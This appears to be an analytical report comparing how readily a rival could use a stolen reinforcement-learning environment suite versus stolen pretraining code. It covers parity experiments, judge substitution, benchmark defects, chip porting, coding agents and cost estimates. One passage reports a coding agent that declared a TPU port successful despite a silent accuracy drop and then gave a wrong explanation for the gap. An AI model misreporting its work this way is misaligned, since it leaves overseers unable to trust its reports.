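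Timeouts raise the same problem because developers often set them from the speed of particular models. For Harbor-Index, their set of 82 hard tasks, Shi and colleagues typically allowed 1.2 times the runtime of the fastest leading model. Of their 1,476 attempts, 453 timed out without an answer. A rival with a slower inference server would have more attempts time out, including some that would otherwise have reached a correct answer.

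A rival can avoid much of this by raising the limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted an eight-hour timeout for every task after test runs with generous resources, and leading models now rarely or never reach it. However, failed attempts can then occupy machines for longer.

### Changing the judge model

Test scripts usually give the same result for the same files if the container is intact. If the rival has to replace a judge model, the new model may give a different result.

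Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. On one dataset of deliberately tricky answer pairs, accuracy ranged from 46% for a very small Qwen model to 90% for GLM-5.1, a large Chinese model. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models on the pairwise datasets. No judge was best on all four datasets, so a replacement that works well for one kind of task may be worse for another.

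Strong judges also made errors unrelated to the answers' content. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts. Asking a weak judge several times barely helped, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. The smallest Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. These experiments used short answers, mostly in pairs, so the results may differ for long agent attempts.

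Two judge models can be close substitutes on some tasks. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts and judge models marked which criteria each answer met on 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.589 between two experts. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 0.603 and 0.605 against the experts, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.535. A rival could probably replace o4-mini with GPT-4.1 on these tasks without much harm, although two judges that agree equally well with experts can still disagree with each other on particular answers.

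One judge can also be consistently stricter than another. In *SLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models summarise incident logs, two judges gave 14 models average scores that differed by up to 0.12 but ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. As the first section explained, a uniformly harsher judge would train a model in much the same direction. But the training signal depends on ranking, say, eight attempts at one task, which is much harder than ranking 14 models by their averages. Judges are noisy at that level. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in leading models on research and coding tasks. Weaker judges were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a rival needs the owner's judge prompt as well as a good model.

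Judge errors do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a substitute judge rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If the model solves a task half the time, the judge rewards correct answers in 45% of all attempts and wrong answers in 5%, so 90% of the rewards go to correct answers. If the model solves the task 2% of the time, the judge rewards correct answers in 1.8% of attempts and wrong answers in 9.8%, so about 84% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

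### Running a parity experiment

A parity experiment tests for all these changes at once. Shi and colleagues made it a required step for each Harbor adapter:

1. **Run the reference solutions.** Each should earn full marks in the port. If one fails, either the port or the original task has a fault.
2. **Choose an agent that can run on both sides.** If the original benchmark has its own agent, the engineers move that agent into Harbor. If the benchmark was written for a model with no tools, they add the same agent to both versions.
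3. **Match everything else.** Both sides use the same model, tools, prompt, sampling settings and limits. Any small change to a prompt has to apply to both.
4. **Choose the tasks.** Most adapters use the full set, and the most expensive ones use a sample.
5. **Run each side several times,** usually three, and calculate the mean and its standard error, s/√k, where s is the standard deviation across the k runs.
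6. **Compare the means.** If they differ by more than the standard errors can explain, the engineers look for the cause and run the experiment again.

Suppose three runs of the original score 48%, 50% and 52%, and three runs of the port score 45%, 47% and 49%. The means differ by 3 points. Each set of runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, so each mean has a standard error of 2/√3 ≈ 1.15, and the difference between the means has a standard error of √(1.15² + 1.15²) ≈ 1.6. With only three runs a side, a conventional test at the 95% level needs a gap of about 4.5 points to detect a difference, so this port would pass even though it might be slightly broken.

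The experiments test a much smaller share of some benchmarks than of others. Shi and colleagues used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but only 100 of 4,428 problems from an olympiad mathematics set and 10 of 1,507 tasks from CyberGym, a security benchmark whose full set of images would take up about 10 terabytes. For several benchmarks, they checked the port against an earlier port that had been compared with the original, and small errors can add up over successive comparisons.

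### How large a gap noise can hide

Language models give different answers to the same task, so two runs of the same benchmark rarely get the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness.

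The size of gap that a parity experiment can detect follows from the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the difference between two sides with n independent attempts each is

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

At a 50% pass rate with 300 attempts a side, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is √(0.5/300) ≈ 0.041. A gap has to be about 1.96 standard errors, or 8 percentage points, to be significant at the 95% level. The 6-point effect of removing resource limits in Anthropic's experiment would therefore look like noise in a test of this size.

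Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, which reduces the noise when both sides use the same tasks. If the model solves half the tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, the average is still 50%, but the threshold falls to about 4.8 points.

Running more attempts also helps, though slowly. At a 50% pass rate, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 4,800 attempts per side. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on about 300,000 attempts, or roughly a dollar each, so both sides together might cost around $10,000, which is little for a lab that pays hundreds of dollars for a single task.

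Even a precise average score can hide broken tasks. If a port breaks 10% of the tasks in a suite, the score falls by 5 points for a model that passes half its attempts, but by only half a point for one that passes 5%. Parity experiments are therefore least useful for the hardest tasks, which a strong rival would most want.

### What broke in the Harbor ports

The Harbor adapters, which cover more than 80 benchmarks, are the largest public porting effort and provide the best available evidence of what goes wrong in porting. Shi and colleagues, who trained five reviewers for the three-stage review described earlier, report that small differences in prompts, tool settings, container images or scoring scripts can change a score by several points even when the tasks are the same.

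These checks did not catch the GAIA2 fault from the first section, in which the port never triggers the events that the grader waits for. In one attempt at a broken task, Claude Code took 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty notification lists.

The port had passed all 800 reference solutions and gone through a parity experiment on 100 tasks. These checks probably missed the fault because the adapter has two modes. One runs the benchmark's own agent and the reference solutions, and the other connects ordinary agents such as Claude Code through a separate server. The parity experiment used GAIA2's own agent, so it may never have tested the second mode. A rival that uses its own harness with a stolen suite could encounter the same kind of fault.

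The port of MMAU, an audio understanding benchmark, has a different fault. It gives the agent only a transcript of the recording, so no model can judge a speaker's emotion or identity. The reference solutions all passed here too, because a stored answer earns full marks without the audio.

Most of the other broken tasks that Shi and colleagues describe were already faulty in the original benchmarks. To build Harbor-Index, they kept the 1,311 tasks that three leading models solved in no more than a third of 18 attempts. An automated audit cut these to 307, and 14 human reviewers then checked those. About a third of the hardest candidates across more than 30 benchmarks were broken rather than difficult.

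Some graders checked for requirements that were missing from the instructions. In one SWE-bench Pro task, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests, and the other six required a dictionary format that was not in the problem description. Other graders had the wrong answer. For one question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the judge rejected the mathematically correct answer in all 18 attempts.

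Some original benchmarks also had reference solutions that failed their own graders:

| Benchmark | Reference solutions that pass | Main cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99.2% | Data or infrastructure errors |
| SWT-Bench | 97.7% | A parsing rule finds no tests in nine tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | 97% | Invalid solutions and timeouts |
| ScienceAgentBench | 93.1% without GPUs | The other tasks need GPUs |
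| GSO, which rewards faster code | 87.3% | Timing varies between runs |

Finding defects in a third of the hardest tasks doesn't mean a third of all tasks have them, because tasks chosen for their high failure rate are more likely to be defective. But Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found a similar share, with defects in 28 (31%). Some of these appeared when outside software changed after release. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. Such defects do more harm in training than the small change in ranking suggests, because the grader gives a zero to correct work on the affected tasks.

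Faults in the original suite don't make it harder to port, since the owner's copy has them too. But the owner may know which tasks to skip. Shi and colleagues record known failures in each adapter's documentation and leave the tasks in the dataset, so anyone who copied only the tasks would get the broken ones without the warning. The owner also keeps maintaining the suite after a theft. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight in version 4.0 alone, and an older copy would have none of those changes.

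### Checking a port without the original

An open-source project can run both the original and the port in a parity experiment, but a rival with a stolen suite can run only the port, because the original would need the owner's sandboxes and harness. If the rival's model scores 12%, the rival can't tell whether the same model would have scored 12% or 30% in the owner's setup.

The rival may also lack the judge. If the judge is a commercial model such as GPT-4.1, the rival can call it for as long as the provider offers it. A judge that the owner trained is harder to replace, because it may have learned from thousands of private grading examples.

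A rival also can't ask the people who wrote the tasks how the graders work, so it has to learn from the code what a colleague could explain in a minute. Shi and colleagues found benchmarks that depended on a particular branch of a code repository, a particular tokenizer or a hidden rule for extracting the answer. The grader for SWE-bench Pro silently rejected any reference solution that didn't end with a newline.

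Logs taken with the suite would restore part of this if they include the model's final files and the reward for each past attempt. A rival could then run its copy of the grader on the same files and compare the rewards one by one. Shi and colleagues did something similar for SWT-Bench, which had no script for running an agent. They ran the agent in Harbor and passed its output to the original grader.

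Regrading recorded attempts is much more precise than a normal parity experiment because the model doesn't have to attempt the task again. If 300 recorded attempts all get the same reward as before, the share of similar attempts that would get a different one is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/300). With 300 fresh attempts on each side, gaps of up to 8 points could go unnoticed.

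The logs can't show whether the rest of the port is right. Under Terminal-Bench's version rules, its maintainers can regrade old attempts after changing the grader, but have to run new ones after changing the prompt, tools or resources. A recorded attempt bypasses the port's memory limits, timeouts and simulated events, so regrading the GAIA2 logs might have shown perfect agreement while every new attempt failed.

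A rival can also use logs to choose a substitute for a private judge, by comparing the substitute's verdicts with the owner's. But a small sample may not be enough. *SLS-Bench* used ten problems to select its first judge, which proved slightly too strict in large runs. Rewriting the rubric didn't fix this, so *SLS-Bench* added a second judge to balance the first.

Reference solutions are easier to use and probably more common, since an owner needs them to check its own tasks. Running them catches broken images, missing libraries and timeouts that are far too short. The GAIA2 and MMAU faults show that a task can pass this check and still be impossible for an agent.

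A rival can also find faults without the owner's data by looking at how attempts fail. Shi and colleagues found errors in the answer key of a long-document benchmark where all 16 combinations of model and harness gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. In a coding benchmark, 14 runs from five combinations produced identical failure output because the tests imported the code under a name that the instructions didn't give. A lab with several strong models can run checks like these on thousands of tasks.

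A port doesn't have to grade like the original. If the rival fixes the owner's broken grader, the port will fail a parity experiment but train the model better. For most coding tasks, the copied tests, the reference solution and a few strong models are probably enough to get a grader that rewards good work and rejects bad work. Tasks with a private judge are harder to check. So are hard tasks that depend on simulated events, because a model that always fails gives the rival nothing to compare.

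## Comparing the work with porting pretraining code

A rival with a faulty port of an environment suite can isolate one task and look for the fault on a single machine. This is less often possible with pretraining code, because a run usually takes thousands of chips for weeks and much of the code exists to keep those particular chips busy.

### What pretraining code depends on

| Part | What it does | What it depends on |
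|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Carry out operations such as attention on the chip | Chip type and the vendor's software |
| Parallelism layout | Splits the model and the data across chips | Memory per chip, speed of the links, number of chips |
| Data pipeline | Feeds tokens to every chip | Storage system and location of the corpus |
| Checkpointing | Saves the state of the run | Storage speed and parallelism layout |
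| Failure recovery | Skips, retries or restarts after a fault | The faults that the hardware tends to produce |

A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, unrelated to the operating system kernel that containers share. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's training system, which runs the same model on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips but uses a different attention kernel on each. A general compiler gives reasonable speed on all three, but to get the best speed, Apple's engineers add hand-tuned kernels and compiler hints, and decide for each workload which intermediate results to store and which to recompute.

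The lower rows of the table depend more on the cluster than on the chip. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group trained its Ling models on several kinds of accelerator. Its clusters came with different storage systems, so the engineers built their own system. Saving a checkpoint on 512 accelerators took 90 seconds with that system and 240 seconds with a standard alternative. They also needed a tool to copy data between sites, because just listing 190 million files one request at a time took more than six hours.

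### Moving one run to another cluster

Suppose a rival with Huawei Ascend chips steals code from a lab that trains on TPUs. The code is for a model with 300 billion parameters, about the size of the largest Ling model.

The model has to be divided differently among chips with a different amount of memory. With the common Adam method, a trainer usually keeps three 32-bit numbers per parameter (the weight and two running averages), or 3.6 terabytes in total. That fills at least 19 of Google's TPU v7 chips, which have 192 GB each according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), or 57 Ascend 910B chips with 64 GB each. Intermediate results need additional memory.

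With three times as many chips, the rival has to choose a new layout. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix multiplication among several chips, which then exchange results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips and moves less data. *MindVL* (2025), a report on training a multimodal model on Ascend, gives a speed of only 64 GB/s between cards, which lack an equivalent of Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. Zeng and colleagues found that tensor parallelism over slow links can spend more than half its time on communication, though they measured this while running a finished model, not training one.

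*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that its developers moved from GPUs to Huawei's Ascend chips. A single import statement redirected calls meant for Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's software, so they didn't have to edit every reference to CUDA. But they had to rebuild the mixture-of-experts computation, because the original used a kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. They also gave each process its own cache folder, because processes on the same machine would otherwise write the same files at the same time.

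The recovery rules also need rechecking. When the loss (the model's prediction error) jumps and stays high, Ant's trainer skips that update, saves the data and tries the step again. If the loss jumps again, the trainer lowers the learning rate for that step. Bad data or a faulty accelerator can cause such jumps, so the rival would have to learn which ones matter on its own hardware.

A capable team could do all of this. In AXLearn, about ten lines of settings configure the layout for one type of TPU, because Apple had already built support for that chip. The rival's work depends on whether someone has already built support for its chips into the stolen code. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Anthropic trains and serves its Claude models on a cluster of roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Code written only for those chips would need a port before it was much use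 outside Amazon's cloud.

### A working port can still be slow

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, measured how much speed a port to Ascend loses. They used a public speed contest in which programmers train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each port had to reach the same loss at the same training step, so only the time could change. For one of the fastest entries, the results were:

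| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, compiled | 128 seconds |
| H100, without the compiler | 338 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, first working port | 563 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, after 12 hours of tuning by a general coding agent | 419 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, after 12 hours of tuning by TrainBridge | 283 seconds |

The last two figures are averages of three tuning runs. TrainBridge is also built on a coding agent, but it first studies what Nvidia's compiler did to the program and looks for the same inefficiencies in the Ascend version.

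Hardware explains only part of the gap. The Ascend chip has about 76% of the H100's peak throughput, and that difference alone would give a time of about 168 seconds (128/0.76). Most of the remaining delay probably comes from software, since Huawei's compiler didn't produce a program that could run the whole workload. Across 27 entries, tuning cut the average gap with the GPU from 4.0 times to 2.0 times.

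Running at half speed matters much more in pretraining than in a sandbox. A pretraining run that takes 60 days on the owner's chips takes 120 on a port that is half as fast, and the rival pays for the extra 60 days. A grader that takes 20 seconds instead of 10 adds little time to an attempt in which the model works for several minutes.

Pretraining code can also be slow on the chip it was written for. *Arkios* (2026) describes a custom program for pretraining a small English-Nepali model on Nvidia GPUs. At first the program used only 3.1% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed because of two hidden defects in how it called the attention kernel. Fixing them raised the figure to 42.95%, almost 14 times as much. Anyone who had copied the program before the fix would have got the slow version, with no error message to explain it.

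However, porting to other chips is getting easier. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which lets ordinary PyTorch programs run on TPUs. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes using it to move one fine-tuning project with 28 lines of new executable code. Training ran 1.86 times faster than on an Nvidia L4 and cost 25% less. The L4 is a modest GPU and the job used a single chip, so a large pretraining run could turn out very differently.

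### Faults that appear on only one platform

The same study shows that a port can appear to work and still train a worse model. Sun and colleagues had Claude Code move a text-classification project from a GPU to a TPU. The model reached 86.53% accuracy on the GPU and 86.54% on one TPU chip, but only 84.89% on four chips with the same settings. The program finished without an error or warning, and the agent reported success.

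The cause was probably a change in the order of averaging and clipping gradients. Clipping shrinks a gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit. The GPU version averaged the gradients of all 32 examples and then clipped the result. On the four TPU chips, an old version of a library clipped each chip's gradient before averaging across chips.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping limit is 1, and the four chips compute gradients of 3, 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 1, which is within the limit, so the correct update is 1. If each chip clips before averaging, the 3 becomes 1 and the average falls to 0.5, so the update is half as large as it should be. A single-chip test can't reveal this fault, because with nothing to average, both orders give the same result.

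Sun and colleagues didn't rerun the job with the order corrected, so the explanation isn't certain. When asked, the agent attributed the gap to the TPU's lower numerical precision, which can't be right because the one-chip run used the same precision.

Ant's engineers had a similar problem with a far larger model. Before moving Ling to new hardware, they checked that the basic operations and the communication between chips gave matching results, allowing for rounding. The loss curves still diverged once large-scale training began. They then aligned the attention, feed-forward and routing code between platforms, and found faults in tensor parallelism, an auxiliary part of the loss and some communication steps. They also found errors in the routing gradients in the backward pass. Each of these could look negligible in a unit test, but the effects built up over many updates.

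Afterward, the finished model scored almost the same on two kinds of accelerator, which Zeng and colleagues identify only by letter. It got 82.33% and 82.52% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The largest gap was two questions out of 30 on a mathematics exam. So a skilled team can port a pretraining run and get an equivalent model. Ant had the advantage of owning both versions, so it could compare them step by step.

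Labs that know their hardware well also run into platform faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs. An operation that picks out the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behavior also depended on the surrounding operations and on whether debugging tools were on, and the code that reproduced it on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were noticing.

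That bug affected models in service, but it matters for both kinds of theft because an inference server with the same bug would produce bad rollouts in any environment. A rival training on stolen environments uses an inference server it already runs, but a rival that adopts someone else's pretraining code on a new chip may be the first to hit such a bug.

### The two thefts row by row

| | Environment suite | Pretraining code |
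|---|---|---|
| Hardware dependence | Ordinary processors for most tasks | Kernels and layout suited to one type of chip and cluster |
| Testing in pieces | One task at a time, often with a reference solution | Single operations and small runs, which miss faults in how the parts combine |
| Compute needed to confirm the port | One machine per task | A few chips for many faults, and a large cluster for the rest |
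| Silent failures | Wrong rewards on some of the tasks | A worse or slower model from the whole run |
| Open substitutes | Large public task collections, many with defects | Several complete training frameworks |
| What a reader learns without running it | Which skills the lab trains and how it scores them | Architecture, settings and training tricks |

The hardware row can be checked against a reinforcement learning project that changed chips. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning and tests it on Ascend 910B chips as well as GPUs. The move to Ascend involved turning off PyTorch's compiler, no longer splitting the model across chips during sampling, and changing how the model connects to vLLM. These changes were all in the trainer or the inference server, and the school mathematics problems stayed the same. The test used only one machine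 with eight chips and a simple grader, but a container that runs Django's tests doesn't depend on which chip produced the commands either.

Being able to test each task separately greatly improves the odds of a useful port. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks and a pretraining program has 50 components, and each has an independent 98% chance of surviving a port. On average, 49 of the tasks work, and the rival can train on those. The pretraining program works properly only if every component does, which has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Real tasks share graders and services, so one fault can break many of them at once. But a broken task usually leaves the others usable, whereas wrong gradient clipping affects every update.

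Training code also seldom comes with tests. Of the 148 research repositories that Sun and colleagues collected, seven contained any. Each task in an environment suite comes with a test because it needs a grader to produce the reward.

The gap in the compute row is smaller in dollars than one might expect, and a large lab could afford either sum. At the $1.20 an hour that Sun and colleagues' study gives for a small TPU chip, a three-day test on 1,024 chips costs about $88,000, and newer chips cost more. Three attempts at each of 10,000 tasks cost about $30,000 at the roughly one dollar per attempt that the Harbor project paid.

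The rival can port environments in stages, without reserving a cluster. It can check 100 tasks, start using the ones that pass, and fix the rest later. A pretraining test, by contrast, ties up a thousand chips and produces one loss curve, and if the curve looks wrong, the fault could be almost anywhere in the program. Some problems don't show up in smaller tests. Zeng and colleagues found that on thousands of accelerators, the standard way of saving checkpoints assigned most of the writing to a few machines. Spreading the writing out halved the delay on a 5,000-accelerator job.

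Some faults do show up early. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes training a video model on Trainium2 with a program that rejected every misconfiguration it could detect before the first step, such as a number of processes that didn't match the layout. The four-chip TPU run had 54% accuracy at step 500 of 36,816, against 73% on the GPU, so anyone with the GPU's curve to compare could have seen the fault after about 1% of the run.

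A thief may not have that curve, because someone who steals Trainium code and owns only GPUs can't run the original. Published results are a poor replacement. In three of Sun and colleagues' ten projects, the original code did not reproduce the paper's claim even on a GPU. Stolen training logs would help a great deal here, just as recorded attempts help a rival check a grader.

### When pretraining code is the easier theft

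The comparison so far assumes that the rival wants to run the stolen program. A lab that can train on environments probably already has a working pretraining system, and if it doesn't, it can download one. Lee, Lan and colleagues compared ten open frameworks in 2025. All ten ran on GPUs and six ran on TPUs. Apple's own framework also supports Trainium, is free to use and has trained thousands of models. A rival with one of these systems might never run the stolen code. It could instead read the code for ideas and add them to its own trainer, where the kernels and layout already work.

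Ling's routing warmup shows how small such an idea can be. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the sub-networks for each token, and early in training it can overload a few of them. Ant's engineers mix random scores with the router's own and fade them out:

ŝ = α·s + (1 − α)·(μ + σ·ε), with α = min(i/W, 1)

Here s is the router's score, μ and σ are the running average and spread of its scores, ε is a random number, i is the current step and W is the length of the warmup. At step 0 the scores are entirely random, and from step W onward they are the router's own. An engineer could add this to almost any trainer in a few lines of code. Ant published this trick, but a lab's unpublished tricks may be just as compact, and they don't depend on the chip.

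The Arkios developers seem to share this view of where the value lies, though they made the opposite choice about what to keep private. They keep their training program proprietary but say their report has enough detail to reproduce the approach. A reader still has to test whether an idea helps a different model, and settings such as the learning rate may need to change with the size of the run, but this is routine research work.

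By reading an environment suite, a rival can also learn which skills a lab considers worth training and how it words its rubrics. But most of the value is in the volume of tasks, and a rival that has read 10,000 of them but can't run them still has to build working versions.

Some suites depend on their owner's infrastructure as much as any trainer does. A suite whose tasks search a private copy of the web, or whose code drives the owner's sampler, needs the same kind of rebuilding as pretraining code, and the rival can't replace the missing parts with a public framework. Porting pretraining code also avoids most of the kernel work if both labs use the same Nvidia chips.

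Stolen suites of ordinary coding environments are clearly easier to run unmodified than stolen pretraining code. But a few thousand lines of a leading lab's pretraining code might be more valuable than they look to a rival that only wants to improve its existing system, and the difficulty of running them on another stack hardly limits that use.

### How AI coding agents change both costs

In May 2026 a team used Claude agents to port Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, making it one of the largest programs ported this way. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 50 automated workflows translated it in 11 days, a job Sumner thought would have taken a small team a year. At its peak the system wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and two other instances of Claude reviewed each change.

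Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, so he had an incentive to present the result favorably. But the port is in use. Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest public release, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code runs on the Rust port.

Bun has more than eight times as many lines as the open trainer verl, so size alone no longer prevents either kind of stolen code from being ported. A test suite with about a million assertions made the port possible. Because it was written in TypeScript, it could check the Rust version just as it had checked the Zig one. Some of the agents' code compiled cleanly but contained serious memory errors, which the reviewing agents or the tests had to catch.

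Porting environments is closer to Bun's situation than porting pretraining code is. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), coding agents rewrote classic simulators, such as one of a running robot, as faster equivalents for between $0.05 and $6 each. Testing the translations mattered more than writing them. With only one of the several levels of testing, the robot translation still failed after 42 rounds. These simulators are simpler than a clone of office software, but a port of either can be checked by comparing it with the working original.

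Agents can even write environments from scratch. In *AutoEnv* (2025), they turn a theme into a description and then into code, which they repair until it runs. Two language models then try the environment to check that its rewards reflect skill and not luck. A rival could use a similar loop to replace a missing mock service, and would find out within minutes whether it worked.

Accelerator kernels are also fairly easy to test, because a kernel has fixed inputs and a correct output. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) includes 285 such tasks across Nvidia, Google and Huawei hardware, and notes that Huawei's language lacks the automatic build tools the others have. Agents may still need guidance on these tasks. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) used an agent to tune a kernel for Trainium, and had to add constraints supplied by human experts.

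Agents are least reliable at porting whole training programs. In Sun and colleagues' ten migrations, the agent cost $2 to $23 per project, and the median migration took under two hours. Eight of the ten preserved what the original project did. But 53 of 70 attempts failed, and 26 of the failures raised no error. People had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project. The agent was good at stopping attempts that were far too slow, but it never stopped one on its own because the numbers had drifted. These were small fine-tuning jobs that fit on one chip, and a pretraining run has many more places where a silent fault could occur.

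Coding agents may therefore save more engineering hours on a pretraining port than on an environment port, because there is more code to write. They save much less of the cluster time the rival needs to confirm that the result trains properly. For a coding suite, where each port comes with its own test, that cluster time goes mostly to running the tasks.

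## Estimating the usable share of a stolen suite and choosing protections

Each check removes some tasks from a stolen suite, and it removes more of some kinds than of others. To judge a whole suite, an analyst can estimate the losses for each kind of task and add up what remains:

usable tasks = Σ (N × r × g × t), summed over the kinds of task

Here N is the number of tasks of one kind, and r is the share of them that run in the rival's training stack. g is the share of those running tasks that are graded as they were in the original, and t is the share of tasks passing both steps from which the rival's model learns something. Because each share covers only the tasks left after the previous step, no task is counted as lost twice.

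### A suite of 10,000 tasks

The suite below is invented, and so are all its shares:

| Kind of task | Number | Share that runs | Share that grades alike | Tasks that run and grade alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checked by a short program | 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2,793 |
| Repository in a container | 5,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3,825 |
| Clone of a website or application | 1,500 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 630 |
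| Dependent on an internal service | 500 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 7,273 |

About 73% of the tasks in this suite run and grade as before. If half of those also teach the rival's model, about 3,640 tasks are usable, or 36% of the suite.

The estimate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. With 500 container tasks and 5,000 internal-service tasks, the same shares lower the first figure to about 41%. This assumes the rival has repaired nothing. If all 5,000 internal-service tasks used one search index, and a replacement index let 80% of them run, the figure would rise to 58%.

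Counting tasks also gives cheap and expensive ones equal weight. If a code-checked task costs $200, a container task $500 and the other two kinds $2,000 each, the original suite would have cost $7.1 million. The tasks that run and grade the same on the new stack would account for about 53% of that cost, less than their share of the task count, because the cheapest tasks are the easiest to move.

The teaching share affects the result most. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the usable share would fall from 36% to 22%, and at 0.7 it would rise to 51%. Halving the share of clones that run would lower the 73% by only about 3 points. The estimate is slightly low because it leaves out tasks that grade differently but still teach.

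### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The container shares have the best support. Their product is 0.77, and Prime Intellect's checks on public collections kept 85% of the tasks in Scale-SWE and 47% in Multi-SWE. Some of the rejected tasks were faulty from the start. A leading lab has presumably removed many such tasks from its own suite, so I expect a larger share of its container tasks to work than of Multi-SWE's, provided the thief got the images or the code is public.

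The shares for code-checked tasks are high because these tasks depend on little. No public measurements exist for clones or for tasks that call internal services, so those shares are guesses.

The nearest measurement of the teaching share comes from Lee and colleagues, whose small model had mixed results on roughly half the tasks in two benchmarks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a claim by Mercor, a large data vendor, that it trained a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists. Mercor reported that the model's success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. If the claim is right, an American vendor's tasks can teach a Chinese company's model. But it's unclear from the gain how many of the 1,928 tasks contributed to it, and Mercor had a commercial reason to publish a good result.

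An owner can replace the guesses with an estimate by running all the earlier sample tests on the same random set of its tasks. If 36% of 200 sampled tasks run, give matching grades and produce learning, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64/200) ≈ 3.4 points, so the true share is probably within 7 points of 36%. A random sample of 200 from the hypothetical suite would contain only about ten internal-service tasks, too few to judge that kind, so the owner should sample rare kinds more heavily and then weight the results to match the suite's actual mix.

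### What the rival still pays

A thief gets the tasks for nothing but still has to pay for training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, that a lab spends around $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a lab that buys one and trains on it spends $2,600 to $4,400 in total, and a thief avoids 8% to 45% of that. On the rare software task that costs $20,000, the thief avoids 89% of the total.

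For the 3,640 usable tasks in the example, compute would cost about $8.7 million, and the theft would save the rival between $0.7 million and $7.3 million in purchases. Mechanize's compute figure is only a rough guide, because a rival that makes fewer attempts per task would spend less, and Mechanize sells tasks and so benefits if their price looks small compared with the cost of compute.

Eight attempts at each of the 7,273 tasks that run and grade alike would identify many of the useful ones. The attempts would cost about $58,000 at the dollar per attempt that the Harbor project paid, and the rival wouldn't have to spend $2,400 to find out that a task teaches nothing.

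Computing power may limit some rivals more than money does. ChinaTalk cites a study suggesting that rollouts take more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, and argues that this hurts Chinese labs in particular. Rollouts depend on fast memory, and Chinese chips are shorter on that than on raw computing power. ChinaTalk concludes that these labs buy the same environments as American labs partly to avoid wasting rollouts on bad products. A stolen in-house suite would offer the same advantage, because its owner has already discarded many of the tasks that didn't work.

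A theft also saves time, which may be worth more than the suite's purchase price. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and one founder said it was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. A rival can't remove that bottleneck just by paying more. But the tasks lose value as models improve, so a rival that needs a year to port a suite gets much less from it than one that needs a month.

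### The Mercor breach

In 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training data and also sells environments. The breach is the best-known case in which outsiders may have obtained material that AI labs use in reinforcement learning, but an analyst can conclude little from it without knowing what the thieves took.

The break-in began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library in late March. These versions were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them.

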